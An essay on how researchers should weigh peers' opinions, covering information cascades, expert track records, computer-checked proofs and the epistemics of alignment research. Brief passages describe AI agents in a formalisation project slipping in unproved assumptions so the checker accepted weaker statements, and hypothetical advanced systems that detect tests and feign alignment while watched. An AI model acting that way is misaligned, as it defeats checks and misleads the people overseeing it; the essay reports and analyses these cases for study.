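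In 1957, Birge noted that eight earlier results from six investigators, using four different methods, had agreed about twice as well as their stated errors implied. Four methods were unlikely to have faults of the same size in the same direction by chance. He suggested that an experimenter whose first results are far from the accepted value looks for mistakes until he gets close to it, and then stops looking.

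Even if such an experimenter corrects only real mistakes, he will leave in place any that happen to bring him closer to the accepted value. His result is therefore partly a copy of the earlier ones, although he did all the work himself. *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance to the Large Magellanic Cloud*, a 2007 paper about a neighbouring galaxy, describes how easily this can happen in astronomy. An astronomer has to choose among many reasonable inputs, corrections and ways of selecting data, and can unknowingly favour those that lead to the popular value.

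Isaac also gives a reason not to exaggerate the speed-of-light case. Birge calculated the error of the 1935 experiment using only the observations he considered good. If he had used all the observations, the error would have been about 13, and the true value would have been less than one and a half standard errors away. That makes the mistake less surprising, though it doesn't explain why the later results agreed so closely.

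Influence is easier to see when the same person measures something before and after hearing a colleague's answer. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes how the physicist Samuel Barnett measured a magnetic property of the electron whose correct value is about 2. His first two sets of experiments gave 2.0 and 2.3. Then he heard that Einstein and Wander de Haas had obtained about 1, as their theory predicted. He repeated his experiments and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4.

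This is only one case, but it is better evidence of influence than Henrion and Fischhoff's figures, because Barnett had the right answer and moved away from it. Henrion and Fischhoff did find one set of results that was too close to the expected value, for a ratio between two standards of electrical resistance. Given the stated errors, the chance of such close agreement was 1 in 200. But the experimenters already knew that the ratio should be 1 if everyone had calibrated their equipment correctly, so this expectation could have influenced them rather than one another's results.

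### Why sharing evidence can break a cascade

A cascade is much weaker than it looks. In the example with A and B, a thousand people may have followed Carla, but their agreement still rests on only Anna's and Ben's hints. If someone then publishes a test result that favours B and is as reliable as one hint, the odds on A fall from 4:1 to 2:1. If the next person's own hint points to B, she is undecided and follows that hint, so later people learn something new from her choice.

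Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much public results help when private hints are right 75% of the time. With none, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public result per thousand people raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%. If people share their hints as well as their choices, no evidence is lost, and a large enough group almost certainly reaches the right answer.

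Measurements of the speed of light show how evidence from outside a field can have this effect. British engineers who guided aircraft by radar during the Second World War found that the accepted value gave slightly wrong distances. After the war, the American surveyor Carl Aslakson had the same problem when he compared radar distances with ground surveys. He checked his equipment, then calculated the speed that would make the distances match, and got 299,792.4 km/s. In a separate analysis for the Army Map Service, Mary Jane Camplair got 299,792.3 km/s.

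But new evidence can break a cascade only if people notice it. The critical data on β amyloid had been in print for years, and Greenberg doubts that cascades in biomedicine are as fragile as the theory implies.

### When well-informed people mostly talk to those who agree

*Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds*, an April 2026 paper by Stein, Cruz and colleagues, shows in a simulation that even people who share their evidence can divide into camps. Each of 100 people starts with one piece of evidence about whether A or B is true. A is true, and a piece of evidence points to it about 59% of the time on average. People know how reliable each piece is, update by Bayes' rule, and never count the same piece twice.

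People then meet in pairs and share their best evidence. Someone who is 80% confident in A and can share ten pieces of evidence gives her eight best for A and her two best for B. Stein and colleagues varied how much evidence people could share in one meeting and how strongly people preferred to meet others with similar beliefs (homophily).

When people could share a lot of evidence, nearly everyone came to believe A if they met without regard to their beliefs, but the group split into two confident camps if homophily was strong. Those who had started with misleading evidence mostly met each other and quickly exchanged a lot of evidence for B. This made them more confident, and so even less likely to meet anyone who believed A. If they could share only a little at a time, they stayed unsure for longer and met a wider range of people.

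Stein and colleagues measured how far each person moved from their first belief towards certainty in the truth. Across the whole population, when homophily was average, each extra standard deviation of sharing increased this movement by 0.22 standard deviations. Each extra standard deviation of homophily reduced that benefit by 0.16. On these figures, sharing more helps until homophily is about 1.4 standard deviations above average. For people who started out wrong, it helps until homophily is about one standard deviation above average.

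The paper's title is easy to misread. Free sharing did worse than some alternatives when homophily was high, but even under the worst conditions it helped on average, compared with everyone keeping their first belief. Each piece of evidence was more likely to be right than wrong, and most people started on the right side.

The simulated people also fall short of ideal reasoning, because they take each piece of evidence at face value even though they receive a biased selection of it. A person who knew that she mostly met believers in B would expect to hear many arguments for B even if A were true, so she would discount them. Researchers can make this correction at least roughly, for example by asking what someone from a rival school would have shown them.

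### When nobody can check the reasons

These remedies depend on evidence that people can assess. Carla's hint has a known reliability, and so does every piece of evidence in Stein and colleagues' simulation. In a hard-to-check domain, a researcher who explains why she thinks an approach will work may offer only an argument that nobody can test.

Suppose that an argument of this kind convinces 90% of people if it is sound and 80% if it has a hidden flaw. A colleague's report that it convinced her then has a likelihood ratio of 90/80, or about 1.1, and should hardly change anyone's mind. Sharing the argument may even make matters worse, because people who would have made different mistakes on their own can now all make the same one, and each may sincerely report that she examined the reasons for herself.

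Asking more people doesn't solve this, because adding correlated judges improves accuracy only up to a limit. Waiting for new results helps only if they arrive, and a newcomer with better judgment can't break the cascade unless others have a reason to trust her more than the people they already follow.

Researchers who can't check a claim can still reduce copying, for instance by writing down their verdicts before hearing their peers', as a doctor giving a second opinion can do before reading the first. This wouldn't remove mistakes that the researchers all learned from the same teachers.

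Researchers can often trace where an opinion came from even when they can't check whether it is right. A newcomer who hears that twenty people consider an approach hopeless can ask how many of them have worked on it and what the others are relying on. If eighteen are repeating what the other two concluded, she should count the twenty opinions as two at most.

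## Whether a reliable peer can be recognised when claims cannot be tested

A newcomer who has traced twenty opinions back to two researchers still has to decide whether those two are good judges. She could check how often they were right in the past, but Worsnip points out in *Deference to Experts* that this requires a way of knowing the truth that doesn't depend on their word. If she has one, she hardly needs the experts. Otherwise, she can ask somebody else whether they are reliable, but then she needs a reason to trust that person, and so on.

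People call someone an expert either because she has status (others publicly treat her as an authority) or because she is reliable (she is usually right). Reliable people deserve trust but are hard to identify, and people with status, who are easy to identify, can be unreliable. Elizabeth Anderson argues that laypeople can easily identify trustworthy climate scientists. Worsnip replies that her criteria mostly concern status, so they won't persuade anyone who thinks scientific institutions are biased. As a possible compromise, he suggests treating someone as an expert if she has status and there is no strong reason to think her unreliable. In a hard-to-check domain this is close to trusting status alone, because a researcher can be unreliable for decades before anyone has a strong reason to think so.

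The regress can stop if a claim becomes easier to check with time. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman gives the example of a predicted eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, in 2130. Only someone who knows astronomy can assess the prediction today, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe can check it by looking at the sky. People can therefore learn that astronomers are reliable without learning astronomy.

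Records like this build up slowly when each claim takes years to settle. Suppose a newcomer wonders whether a colleague judges 80% of approaches correctly or guesses and is right half the time. Each correct prediction has a likelihood ratio of 80/50, or 1.6. If a big claim takes a decade to settle, the colleague may have only four on his record when he retires. Even if he got all four right, the combined ratio would be only about 6.6, and one guesser in sixteen would do as well. In a field with a hundred guessers, about six would have perfect records, and newcomers would probably hear a lot about them.

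### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

- the arguments each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's
- how many other supposed experts agree with each
- what people who can assess experts think of them, including through degrees and other credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
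- their track records

He thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. If none of the experts' predictions can be checked yet, she has to rely on the other four kinds of evidence, or on the experts' track records on other questions.

Arguments are more useful to a peer than to a novice. A novice often can't tell whether a premise is true, so Goldman suggests that she watch who answers objections more successfully. She may learn only who debates better, a complaint Descartes made about the disputations of the schools. A peer can follow the reasoning itself, but she is then relying on her own judgment, which she hoped her colleague's opinion would supplement. She may also overlook the same flaw he did.

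When counting the experts who agree, Goldman gives no weight to followers who would accept whatever their leader said. Jennifer Lackey replies, in Worsnip's summary, that real experts usually do some checking before they repeat each other's views. That is a good reason to give the later opinions some weight, though authors who repeated the β amyloid claim from review articles may have checked very little.

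Judging a peer's reliability by credentials raises the same problem for the people who granted them. A doctorate shows that older researchers approved of someone's work, but if nobody has tested those researchers' judgment on the question at issue, their approval mainly shows that the person is competent at other things.

When claims cannot be tested, evidence about a peer's interests is the easiest to come by, because a newcomer can learn that a colleague's grant depends on an approach without knowing whether the approach works. This evidence mostly gives her reasons to trust people less, since someone with no stake in a question may still know nothing about it. But it can also make an opinion more informative when that opinion goes against the speaker's interests. The advocate in an earlier example, whose support multiplied a listener's odds that a claim was true by only 1.5, declines to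 support 10% of true claims and 40% of false ones, so when he declines, the listener should divide her odds by 4. A researcher who gives up on her own approach is therefore worth listening to, even if listeners were right to ignore her earlier enthusiasm for it.

### Millgram's doubt and cognitive islands

The philosopher Elijah Millgram doubts that people can choose their experts autonomously. Nguyen (2018) sets out and answers his argument in *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy*. Millgram argues that each specialised field has its own jargon and its own idea of a good argument, so specialists are "logical aliens" to one another. If an expert is someone who produces good arguments, then only people who already know the field can recognise one. Yet practical decisions depend on several fields at once. A recommendation about shielding a nuclear reactor may start from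 particle physics, go through chemistry and end in engineering, and no single person can check every step.

Nguyen replies that experts also produce good results, and outsiders can sometimes recognise those. He uses the term "litmus test" for a test that non-experts can apply. For example, anyone can test a supposed expert axe-thrower by handing them an axe and pointing to a target. Few people can assess an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but everyone can see that planes rarely crash. That is a reason to trust the field, and in turn the people it ranks highly. People can also extend trust from one field to another that overlaps with it, which Philip Kitcher calls indirect calibration. Nuclear engineers rely on theoretical physics, so working reactors are some evidence that the physicists know what they are doing.

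This is a good answer to Millgram for established knowledge in fields with practical applications. But the fact that planes fly is much better evidence for the methods aeronautical engineers have already used than for one engineer's hunch that an untried wing will work.

Millgram also worries that outsiders often don't know the conditions under which an argument fails. In Nguyen's example, a patient whose physical therapist recommends a shoulder exercise starts teaching it to friends. He doesn't know that it won't help shoulders that are stiff from a car accident and can make a certain nerve problem worse. Nguyen thinks choosing better experts won't solve this. He suggests that specialists should often pass on narrow results with instructions and warnings, as a laboratory does with blood test results. A researcher who hears that an approach doesn't work could ask which version failed, and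 under what conditions.

Some fields have no litmus test for expertise and no link to a field that has one. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), Nguyen calls these cognitive islands, because a person needs expertise in the field to recognise another expert in it. Moral and aesthetic judgment may be examples. He doesn't think people in these fields are helpless, since they start with some ability of their own. But someone whose starting judgment is poor may choose advisers who share her mistakes, and their advice makes her judgment worse.

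Some simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a newcomer answers yes-or-no questions and trusts whichever adviser agrees with her more often. One adviser is right 80% of the time. The other has absorbed a mistaken theory and is right only 30% of the time. If everyone's mistakes are independent, the advisers agree with her this often:

| How often the newcomer is right | Agreement with the good adviser | Agreement with the poor adviser |
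|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 46% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 44% | 54% |
| 30% | 38% | 58% |

A newcomer who is right 60% of the time will tend to choose the good adviser, but one who is right 40% of the time will tend to choose the poor one. If the second newcomer adopts the poor adviser's judgment, she moves down to the last row. The next good adviser will then seem even less reliable to her than the first did, and another poor one will seem more reliable.

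A newcomer can't tell from agreement alone which row she is in. Even a few questions with known answers would help, so it matters how isolated the field is. Most hard-to-check sciences share statistical methods, instruments or mathematics with fields where people can test them. She can find out whether a colleague handles these well, but she still has to decide what that implies about his judgment of an untried approach.

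### When experience produces good intuition

Psychologists have studied a similar question about intuition. Daniel Kahneman was known for his work on errors of judgment, and Gary Klein for studying fire commanders who made good decisions without consciously comparing options. They expected to disagree about how far to trust experts' intuitions, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they largely agreed on two requirements:

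- The environment must be regular enough that the cues a person notices are reliably related to what happens next.
- The person must have had enough practice, with feedback good enough to learn those relationships.

Kahneman and Klein argue that an expert's intuition is reliable only if the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities. Chess players and experienced nurses often meet both conditions. People who pick stocks or make long-term political forecasts usually don't, however long they have been doing it. Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor guide, since people can feel just as sure of an intuition when there was nothing for them to learn.

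A researcher's sense that a new approach is hopeless does badly on both requirements. She may see only a handful of comparable approaches through to a clear result, and each will differ from the last in many ways. Her feedback is also selective, because if she persuades people not to try an approach, she won't find out whether it would have worked.

A peer's verdict can even cause the outcome it predicts. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who seemed unusually good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by touch and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them. Similarly, if a senior researcher calls an approach hopeless and it loses funding and students as a result, she may end up with an impressive record of predictions.

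Her other intuitions may still be good. She may have seen hundreds of noisy signals and found out within days what caused them, so a junior colleague would be sensible to listen when she says an instrument looks badly calibrated. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven pattern fractionated expertise. They mention auditors, who may be skilled with hard data such as unpaid accounts but much less so with softer signs of fraud.

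Skill on checkable questions should carry over to nearby uncheckable ones if both depend on the same abilities. Someone who has correctly estimated the noise in many detectors is probably worth believing about the noise in a new design. That record is a weaker reason to trust them on whether the detector will be worth building, since that also depends on costs, rival methods and what there is to detect. Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts is discouraging, because experts predicted events in their own specialities hardly better than experts from other fields did.

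A researcher who can't tell whether a colleague's skill on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones should give the colleague's claims some weight, but less than the record alone would suggest. Most disagreement about whom to trust may be about whether skill carries over, since people often agree on the colleague's record.

### Proofs by trusted authors

Mathematicians have better feedback than most researchers, because they agree on what a proof is and anyone with enough skill and time can check one. But long proofs take so much work to check that readers often rely on the author's reputation. When somebody checks the proof properly years later, readers can see how well relying on reputation worked.

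In *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014), Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described a mistake in one of his own papers. From 1993, several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work, but none of them noticed that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. Voevodsky found the mistake only when he lectured on the material in 1999–2000, while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. The lemma was false as stated, but Voevodsky proved a weaker and more complicated version that was enough for all the applications.

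Voevodsky's explanation was that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author, is hard to check, and resembles arguments known to be correct. If he is right, a good reputation makes people less likely to find an author's mistakes. Ten years without an objection are then weaker evidence for a lemma if its author is famous than if its author is unknown, provided that people read the unknown author's lemma at all.

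His other case was harder to settle. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument implying that a theorem Voevodsky had published with Mikhail Kapranov about a decade earlier was false. Simpson hadn't found a mistake in their proof, so it wasn't obvious which side was wrong. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Voevodsky remained sure of the theorem until 2013, when he realised that Simpson was right. In the meantime, other mathematicians avoided using the theorem, but nobody publicly challenged him or Kapranov. This protected their own work, but the question stayed open for 15 years in a subject where a proof could have answered it. Experiences like these led Voevodsky to work on computer proof checking.

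### The dispute over the abc conjecture

Reputation was even less help with the abc conjecture, which concerns whole numbers that have no common factor and satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. The product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c* is usually larger than *c*. An exception is 5 + 27 = 32, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5 and their product is 30. The conjecture is that large exceptions are rare, in the sense that for any power greater than 1, there are only finitely many cases where *c* is larger than the product raised to that power.

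In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, about 500 pages long in total, claiming to prove the abc conjecture with a theory he had developed largely alone. Mathematicians took him seriously because he had proved important results in a neighbouring subject, but most who tried to read the papers couldn't follow them. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing the proof with him in Kyoto and concluded that a crucial step had a gap that no small change could repair. Mochizuki answered that they had misunderstood the theory by treating some objects as identical when it requires them to be distinct. A journal he edited published the papers in 2021, though he had withdrawn from handling them.

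Most of Goldman's evidence is of little use to an outsider here. Both sides have excellent records and credentials, and Scholze won a Fields Medal a few months after the visit. Learning enough to assess the arguments takes years, and Mochizuki's supporters could say that the critics hadn't done so. But many of the people who said they understood the theory had learned it from Mochizuki or his close colleagues. That makes the theory look like a cognitive island within mathematics, where the people qualified to judge it are mainly those who have accepted it.

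According to Worsnip, Michael Huemer argues that ordinary people should suspend judgment when experts are widely divided, because it would be hubristic to expect to do better. That seems a little too cautious for Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and by 2006 several teams had written out the details. If a correct proof usually convinces other specialists within a few years, then Mochizuki's failure to convince them is evidence against his proof, though someone who can't read it can't say exactly how strong that evidence is. It is hardly any evidence against the abc conjecture itself, which could be true even if the proof is wrong.

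A Greek news report, Newsbomb's *Για πρώτη φορά, υπολογιστής εντοπίζει σφάλμα σε σημαντική μελέτη φυσικής*, mentions formalisation as a possible way to resolve the dispute. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language precise enough for a computer to check each step. This would give outsiders a nearly decisive test, since they could see whether the proof passes even if they don't understand it.

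### Checking the enormous theorem

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a formalisation of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that mathematicians had accepted on trust for decades. The theorem lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries, much as the primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's mathematicians and engineers directed dozens of AI agents, which in 24 days produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

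Daniel Gorenstein, who led the project to classify the finite simple groups, announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but somebody had misinformed him about the work on one class, the quasithin groups. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith did not fill this gap until 2004, with a 1,221-page proof. In the meantime, anyone who took Gorenstein's word accepted a true theorem in the mistaken belief that it had been proved.

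Most of the errors Axiom found were minor, such as typos, mistakes in tables and conditions authors had forgotten to state. The company counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that it had to resolve, or about one for every 440 pages. According to *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, some of the 34 were slips or missing conditions, while others meant deriving part of the argument again.

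Aschbacher and Smith's own book contained one of the mistakes. A lemma stated that two quantities were equal, but the agents found a group for which one of them is 1 when it should be 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality made the lemma true. But a later argument relied on the equation, so the team had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the affected cases.

The most serious problem was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the unbalanced group theorem, which the classification depends on. Walter assumed that a certain operation on groups in a particular family always produces another group in that family. The agents found a case where it doesn't. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that the theorem and the classification are correct despite the flaw in Walter's proof.

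To repair it, 机器之心 reports, Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two specialists who had worked on the classification. An idea from Solomon's 1976 work suggested another route, which the agents completed by proving a new result. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter route that didn't need the new result and used only methods from the original project, so the specialists' existing knowledge was enough to replace their failed published argument.

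This helps explain how the theorem could be more likely to be right than its proof. If each page had only a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, the chance that 15,000 pages contained none would be about one in three million. People could still reasonably have believed the theorem without thinking every page was right, because specialists had a good sense of which mistakes they could repair, and because decades of work on finite groups had turned up no simple group missing from the list.

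Deference to the specialists therefore worked well for the theorem and less well for the details. Fermat's Last Theorem is a similar case. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a computer-checked proof appeared in September 2026, and that a mathematician with a grant to do the same job said we learned nothing about mathematics from it. But people choose to formalise famous theorems partly because they expect the theorems to be true, so these successes probably make experts look more reliable than they are about less scrutinised claims.

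Claims were less accurate where fewer people had checked the work. The logician Kurt Gödel left notebooks with 663 results for which he had a proof, a sketch of one or an idea for one. UA.News' *AI helped uncover hundreds of unknown theorems in Gödel’s notes* reports that computer checking confirmed about 400 as he had stated them, that about 200 needed clearer wording or extra assumptions, and that about 50 were false. Gödel never published these notes, so they show what he thought probable more than what he would have asserted. Even so, someone who relied on the exact wording would have been wrong about four times in ten, compared with less than one time in ten for someone who needed only the general idea.

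Physicists check their theorems less strictly than mathematicians do. Joseph Tooby-Smith of the University of Bath tried to formalise a widely cited 2006 paper about a model with two Higgs fields, and found that a condition the paper calls sufficient for stability is not sufficient. Newsbomb reports that he thinks the error badly damages the paper but probably not the later work that cites it.

Economists had a similar surprise with a 1976 theorem by Robert Aumann. *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) describes how Axiom's software flagged an assumption that Aumann had stated but never proved. Scott Kominers, who had taught the theorem dozens of times at Harvard, called his colleagues, who told him that "Aumann knows this". They may well have been right, but a student can't learn why the assumption holds from a proof that doesn't show it.

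Computer checking doesn't completely remove the need for trust. Early in Axiom's project, agents sometimes added an unproved assumption and then correctly proved the weaker statement, which Lean accepted. The company had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on such assumptions. Someone still has to confirm that the final statement matches what mathematicians mean by the classification, but this takes far less work than reading 15,000 pages.

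Researchers in other fields can't assume that their specialists would do as well. Group theorists had the kind of feedback that Kahneman and Klein require, because they spent decades finding counterexamples to each other's conjectures and repairing each other's proofs. Even their reliability was uneven, since the classification theorem that a mathematician might have cited in 2000 was true, but anyone who used Walter's assumption in a new proof would have relied on a false claim.

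## Alignment research as a test case

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, including future systems that may be more capable than people. Some of its claims are about existing models, and others about systems nobody has built.

Researchers can often test a claim about a present model within days. For example, they can train a model not to flatter its users, then count how often it still agrees when a user insists on something false. They can't yet test whether the same training would work on a far more capable system, which might detect the test and behave well only while people are watching. Some questions about present models are also hard to settle, such as what information a model has but leaves out of its answers.

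### What a copied opinion leaves out

The alignment researcher TsviBT, who wrote *Tools for deferring gracefully*, spent about a decade on what he considers the field's core problems. In *Dangers of deference* (2022), he argues that a copied opinion lacks the detail that produced it, so whoever copied it can't use it well to choose actions or respond to new evidence.

Suppose two colleagues each give a training method a 20% chance of working on very advanced systems. One expects it to fail as soon as models get larger, while the other expects it to keep working until models are capable enough to deceive their testers. An experiment then shows the method works on a model ten times larger. The first colleague thinks this result is four times as likely if the method will work in the end than if it won't, so her odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50%. The second expected the result either way and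 stays at 20%. Someone who had copied the 20% figure without the reasons wouldn't know which colleague to follow.

TsviBT lists several dangers of deference besides information cascades. People who plan to defer have less reason to look for new information. They may also infer someone's beliefs from his actions, and adopt a belief he never held. These problems get worse when people choose whom to defer to by how many others already defer to him.

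*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* recommends that newcomers study what their predecessors learned but defer as little as possible. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) It says they should assume they already defer on many important questions, find out which, and gradually investigate those questions themselves. To practise, they should invent complete proposals for safe AGI and work out why each would fail, five or ten times as often as seems natural. It also warns against asking "what even is alignment?" as an easy way to seem independent while ignoring what experienced people are trying to explain.

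TsviBT says he gives this advice without evidence or caveats, so a newcomer who follows it because of his ten years' experience is deferring to him about whether to defer. The exercise of breaking proposals partly avoids this problem, because a newcomer can see for herself whether she finds real flaws.

A commenter on *Dangers of deference* suggests that people exploring a field should defer mostly about what is worth investigating. When someone he trusts is confident of a surprising claim, he makes a note to look into it but doesn't change his own opinion. This seems to conflict with TsviBT's later advice that newcomers be especially careful about deferring on the background questions that direct their research. The commenter's rule is safer when it leads researchers to take up a question than when it leads them to drop one, as those who deferred to Thorne's textbook might have dropped interferometers.

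### Following Yudkowsky into decision theory

TsviBT's main example is his own career. Eliezer Yudkowsky has worked on the risks of AGI for more than 20 years and founded an organisation to study them. He took an early interest in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose actions, and many researchers followed him.

In *The problem of graceful deference*, TsviBT says that if asked in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he would have explained that it could show what kinds of agent are possible, and so how people might set an AI's values. He wishes he had first answered "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", and added that it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics. The explanation about agents was also true, but on its own it could lead listeners to think he had chosen the topic independently, when he had largely followed Yudkowsky.

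TsviBT calls Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject, but thinks deference to him led the whole group to put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build AGI. He thinks they could have avoided this mistake without giving up deference if they had said when they were deferring and been more open to strategies they didn't want to pursue themselves. If 30 people say they hold a view mainly because Yudkowsky does, a newcomer knows to count this as one opinion and can check whether Yudkowsky really holds it.

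TsviBT suspects that the expectation of AGI within a decade is also less of a consensus than it seems. A forecast can be right even if it has fewer independent supporters than people think.

Wei Dai, who also worked on decision theory, replied that these researchers didn't need to defer. Nobody can become an expert on tariffs, vaccines and the safety of every food, but someone who plans to spend a career on AI safety can study its main strategic questions first. He listed mistakes that he thought were obvious at the time and had argued against in writing. For example, Yudkowsky thought that a small team could win the race to build AGI while also making it safe, and he expected faster progress on decision theory than anyone has made. Wei Dai also blamed Yudkowsky's confident style for some of the deference.

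TsviBT answered that each of these questions would take at least a career to master, and that he certainly couldn't have mastered them as a beginner. He had also told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer. Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding. Wei Dai took TsviBT's praise of Yudkowsky as a defence of deferring to him, but TsviBT meant that deferring had gone badly even though people had chosen the best person to defer to.

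Still, Wei Dai reasonably objected that people who could have judged for themselves are a poor example of unavoidable deference. He also thought Yudkowsky was better at explaining the background to a problem than at choosing a strategy. TsviBT replied that skill at one is strong evidence of skill at the other.

Wei Dai's case shows that at least one person could form an independent view, but not that most newcomers would have formed a better view than Yudkowsky's, since people remember the critics whose objections held up and forget the others. There is also no agreed test of whether the group chose the wrong strategy. A campaign to stop AGI might have failed too, so TsviBT and Wei Dai's claim that Yudkowsky made strategic mistakes is itself hard to check.

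### How much weight a pioneer's estimates deserve

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, considered Yudkowsky's reliability more directly in response to an essay in which Yudkowsky treated humanity's death from AI as virtually certain. The essay had a large effect on readers although it contained few new arguments. Garfinkel took this as a sign that people were giving weight to the fact that Yudkowsky believed the claim.

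Garfinkel accepted two reasons to give Yudkowsky's risk estimates extra weight. Yudkowsky had probably thought about the problem for longer than anyone else, and he had developed many of the original arguments. But Garfinkel thought that at each stage of his career Yudkowsky had made a dramatic prediction about technology with too much confidence. As a young man, for example, he expected nanotechnology to kill everyone within about a decade. Garfinkel concluded that this record at least offset the two reasons, so people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers.

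Garfinkel later conceded that he hadn't done enough to support this conclusion and that he had picked the examples that came to mind. Examples picked this way are weak evidence of a poor record. Suppose a good forecaster gets 70% of her bold predictions right, a poor one gets 40% right, and each has made 20. A critic looking for four mistakes would find them about 89% of the time for the good forecaster and almost always for the poor one. Finding four mistakes therefore favours the view that a forecaster is poor by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. Garfinkel's nanotechnology example deserves more weight because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's current prediction, but it is only one example.

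Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, agreed that many people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight, but objected that a mixed record comes with breaking new ground. He argued that most people without a mixed record have never made a big claim. He thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had earned a lot of it. Garfinkel answered that his readers already took the risk seriously and now needed to know whether it was nearer 5% or 99%. He added that someone can be the first to see an idea's importance because they are too easily convinced.

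Both points can be right, because Ngo was mostly discussing what is worth investigating and Garfinkel was discussing what is true. A researcher could read all of Yudkowsky's work without giving any weight to his probability estimates.

Ngo also pointed out that judging people by their visible mistakes favours those who say little and those who adjust their opinions towards everyone else's before speaking. People who defer to whoever has made the fewest visible mistakes may therefore be deferring to people who were themselves deferring. Experts who report their independent verdicts, as Dellsén recommends, would look worse on this measure even when their verdicts are more useful to others.

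### Whether judging an idea is easier than producing one

A researcher depends less on other people's reputations if she can judge their ideas herself. Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, has argued that checking research is usually much easier than producing it, in alignment as in other fields. If so, AI systems could also propose solutions, and people could keep the good ones.

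Engineers and scientists can usually try an idea, see it fail and try again. Yudkowsky thinks alignment researchers can't rely on this, because he expects the first serious failure of a sufficiently powerful system to kill everyone. He also expects many problems not to appear in weaker systems. For instance, a system would have to be quite capable before it could deliberately look more aligned than it is. A flawed proposal could then pass all the same tests as a sound one until it was too late to fix the flaw.

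John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that people can overlook an error even when they have plenty of data. He once looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they release, and found estimates of about 1 and 10 milliseconds. He believes the shorter figure measures how long the chemicals take to drift out of the gap between cells. Anyone who repeated the experiment would get the same number, so the mistake would go unnoticed until somebody asked what the experiment measured. Wentworth expects some alignment experiments to have the same fault, though he can't say which.

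Joe Carlsmith, who wrote *Can we safely automate alignment research*, replied that other people can probably test such an explanation once somebody suggests it. He classifies research by the tools available for evaluating it, whatever kind of thinking went into it. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual advance, but physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. Carlsmith reserves the term "conceptual research" for work where neither experiments nor formal methods help much. He thinks a lot of alignment research resembles biology or computer science, where people have a decent record of recognising good work. The rest is more like philosophy or forecasting the distant future, where their record is worse.

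Wentworth's answer was that people can check a criticism but not the absence of one. An author can usually see whether a reviewer is right that a paper has left out something important, but nobody can confirm a reviewer's judgment that nothing is missing. Suppose nine in ten proposals have a serious flaw, and a reviewer finds 60% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. Her objections are worth accepting at once. But out of 100 proposals she will approve the 10 sound ones and 36 flawed ones, so her approval should only raise a colleague's confidence that a proposal is sound from 10% to 22%.

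Even if Christiano is right that judging is easier than producing, people might still judge too badly to rely on the result. If one proposal in 100 is sound and a judge classifies 90% of proposals correctly, only about 8% of those she accepts will be sound. She judges proposals far better than anyone writes them, but she would need several further checks that caught different flaws before she could rely on the proposals she accepts.

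Carlsmith suggests using the testable parts of alignment to improve people's judgment of the rest. Automated researchers could run many experiments on methods for evaluating research and detecting deception. For example, they could plant flaws in safety arguments and measure which reviewers find them. This would provide the feedback needed to develop intuition, but only for the kinds of flaws that somebody already knows how to plant.

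Extending the results to future systems would still take judgment. A commenter on TsviBT's *Abstract advice* wrote that researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can demonstrate what current models do and conjecture about later ones. The commenter knew of no theory that would justify extreme confidence that any of their techniques will keep working.

### When a benchmark can settle the matter

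Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, studied ten easy-to-check failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy and making up facts. For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train the behaviour out of a small open model.

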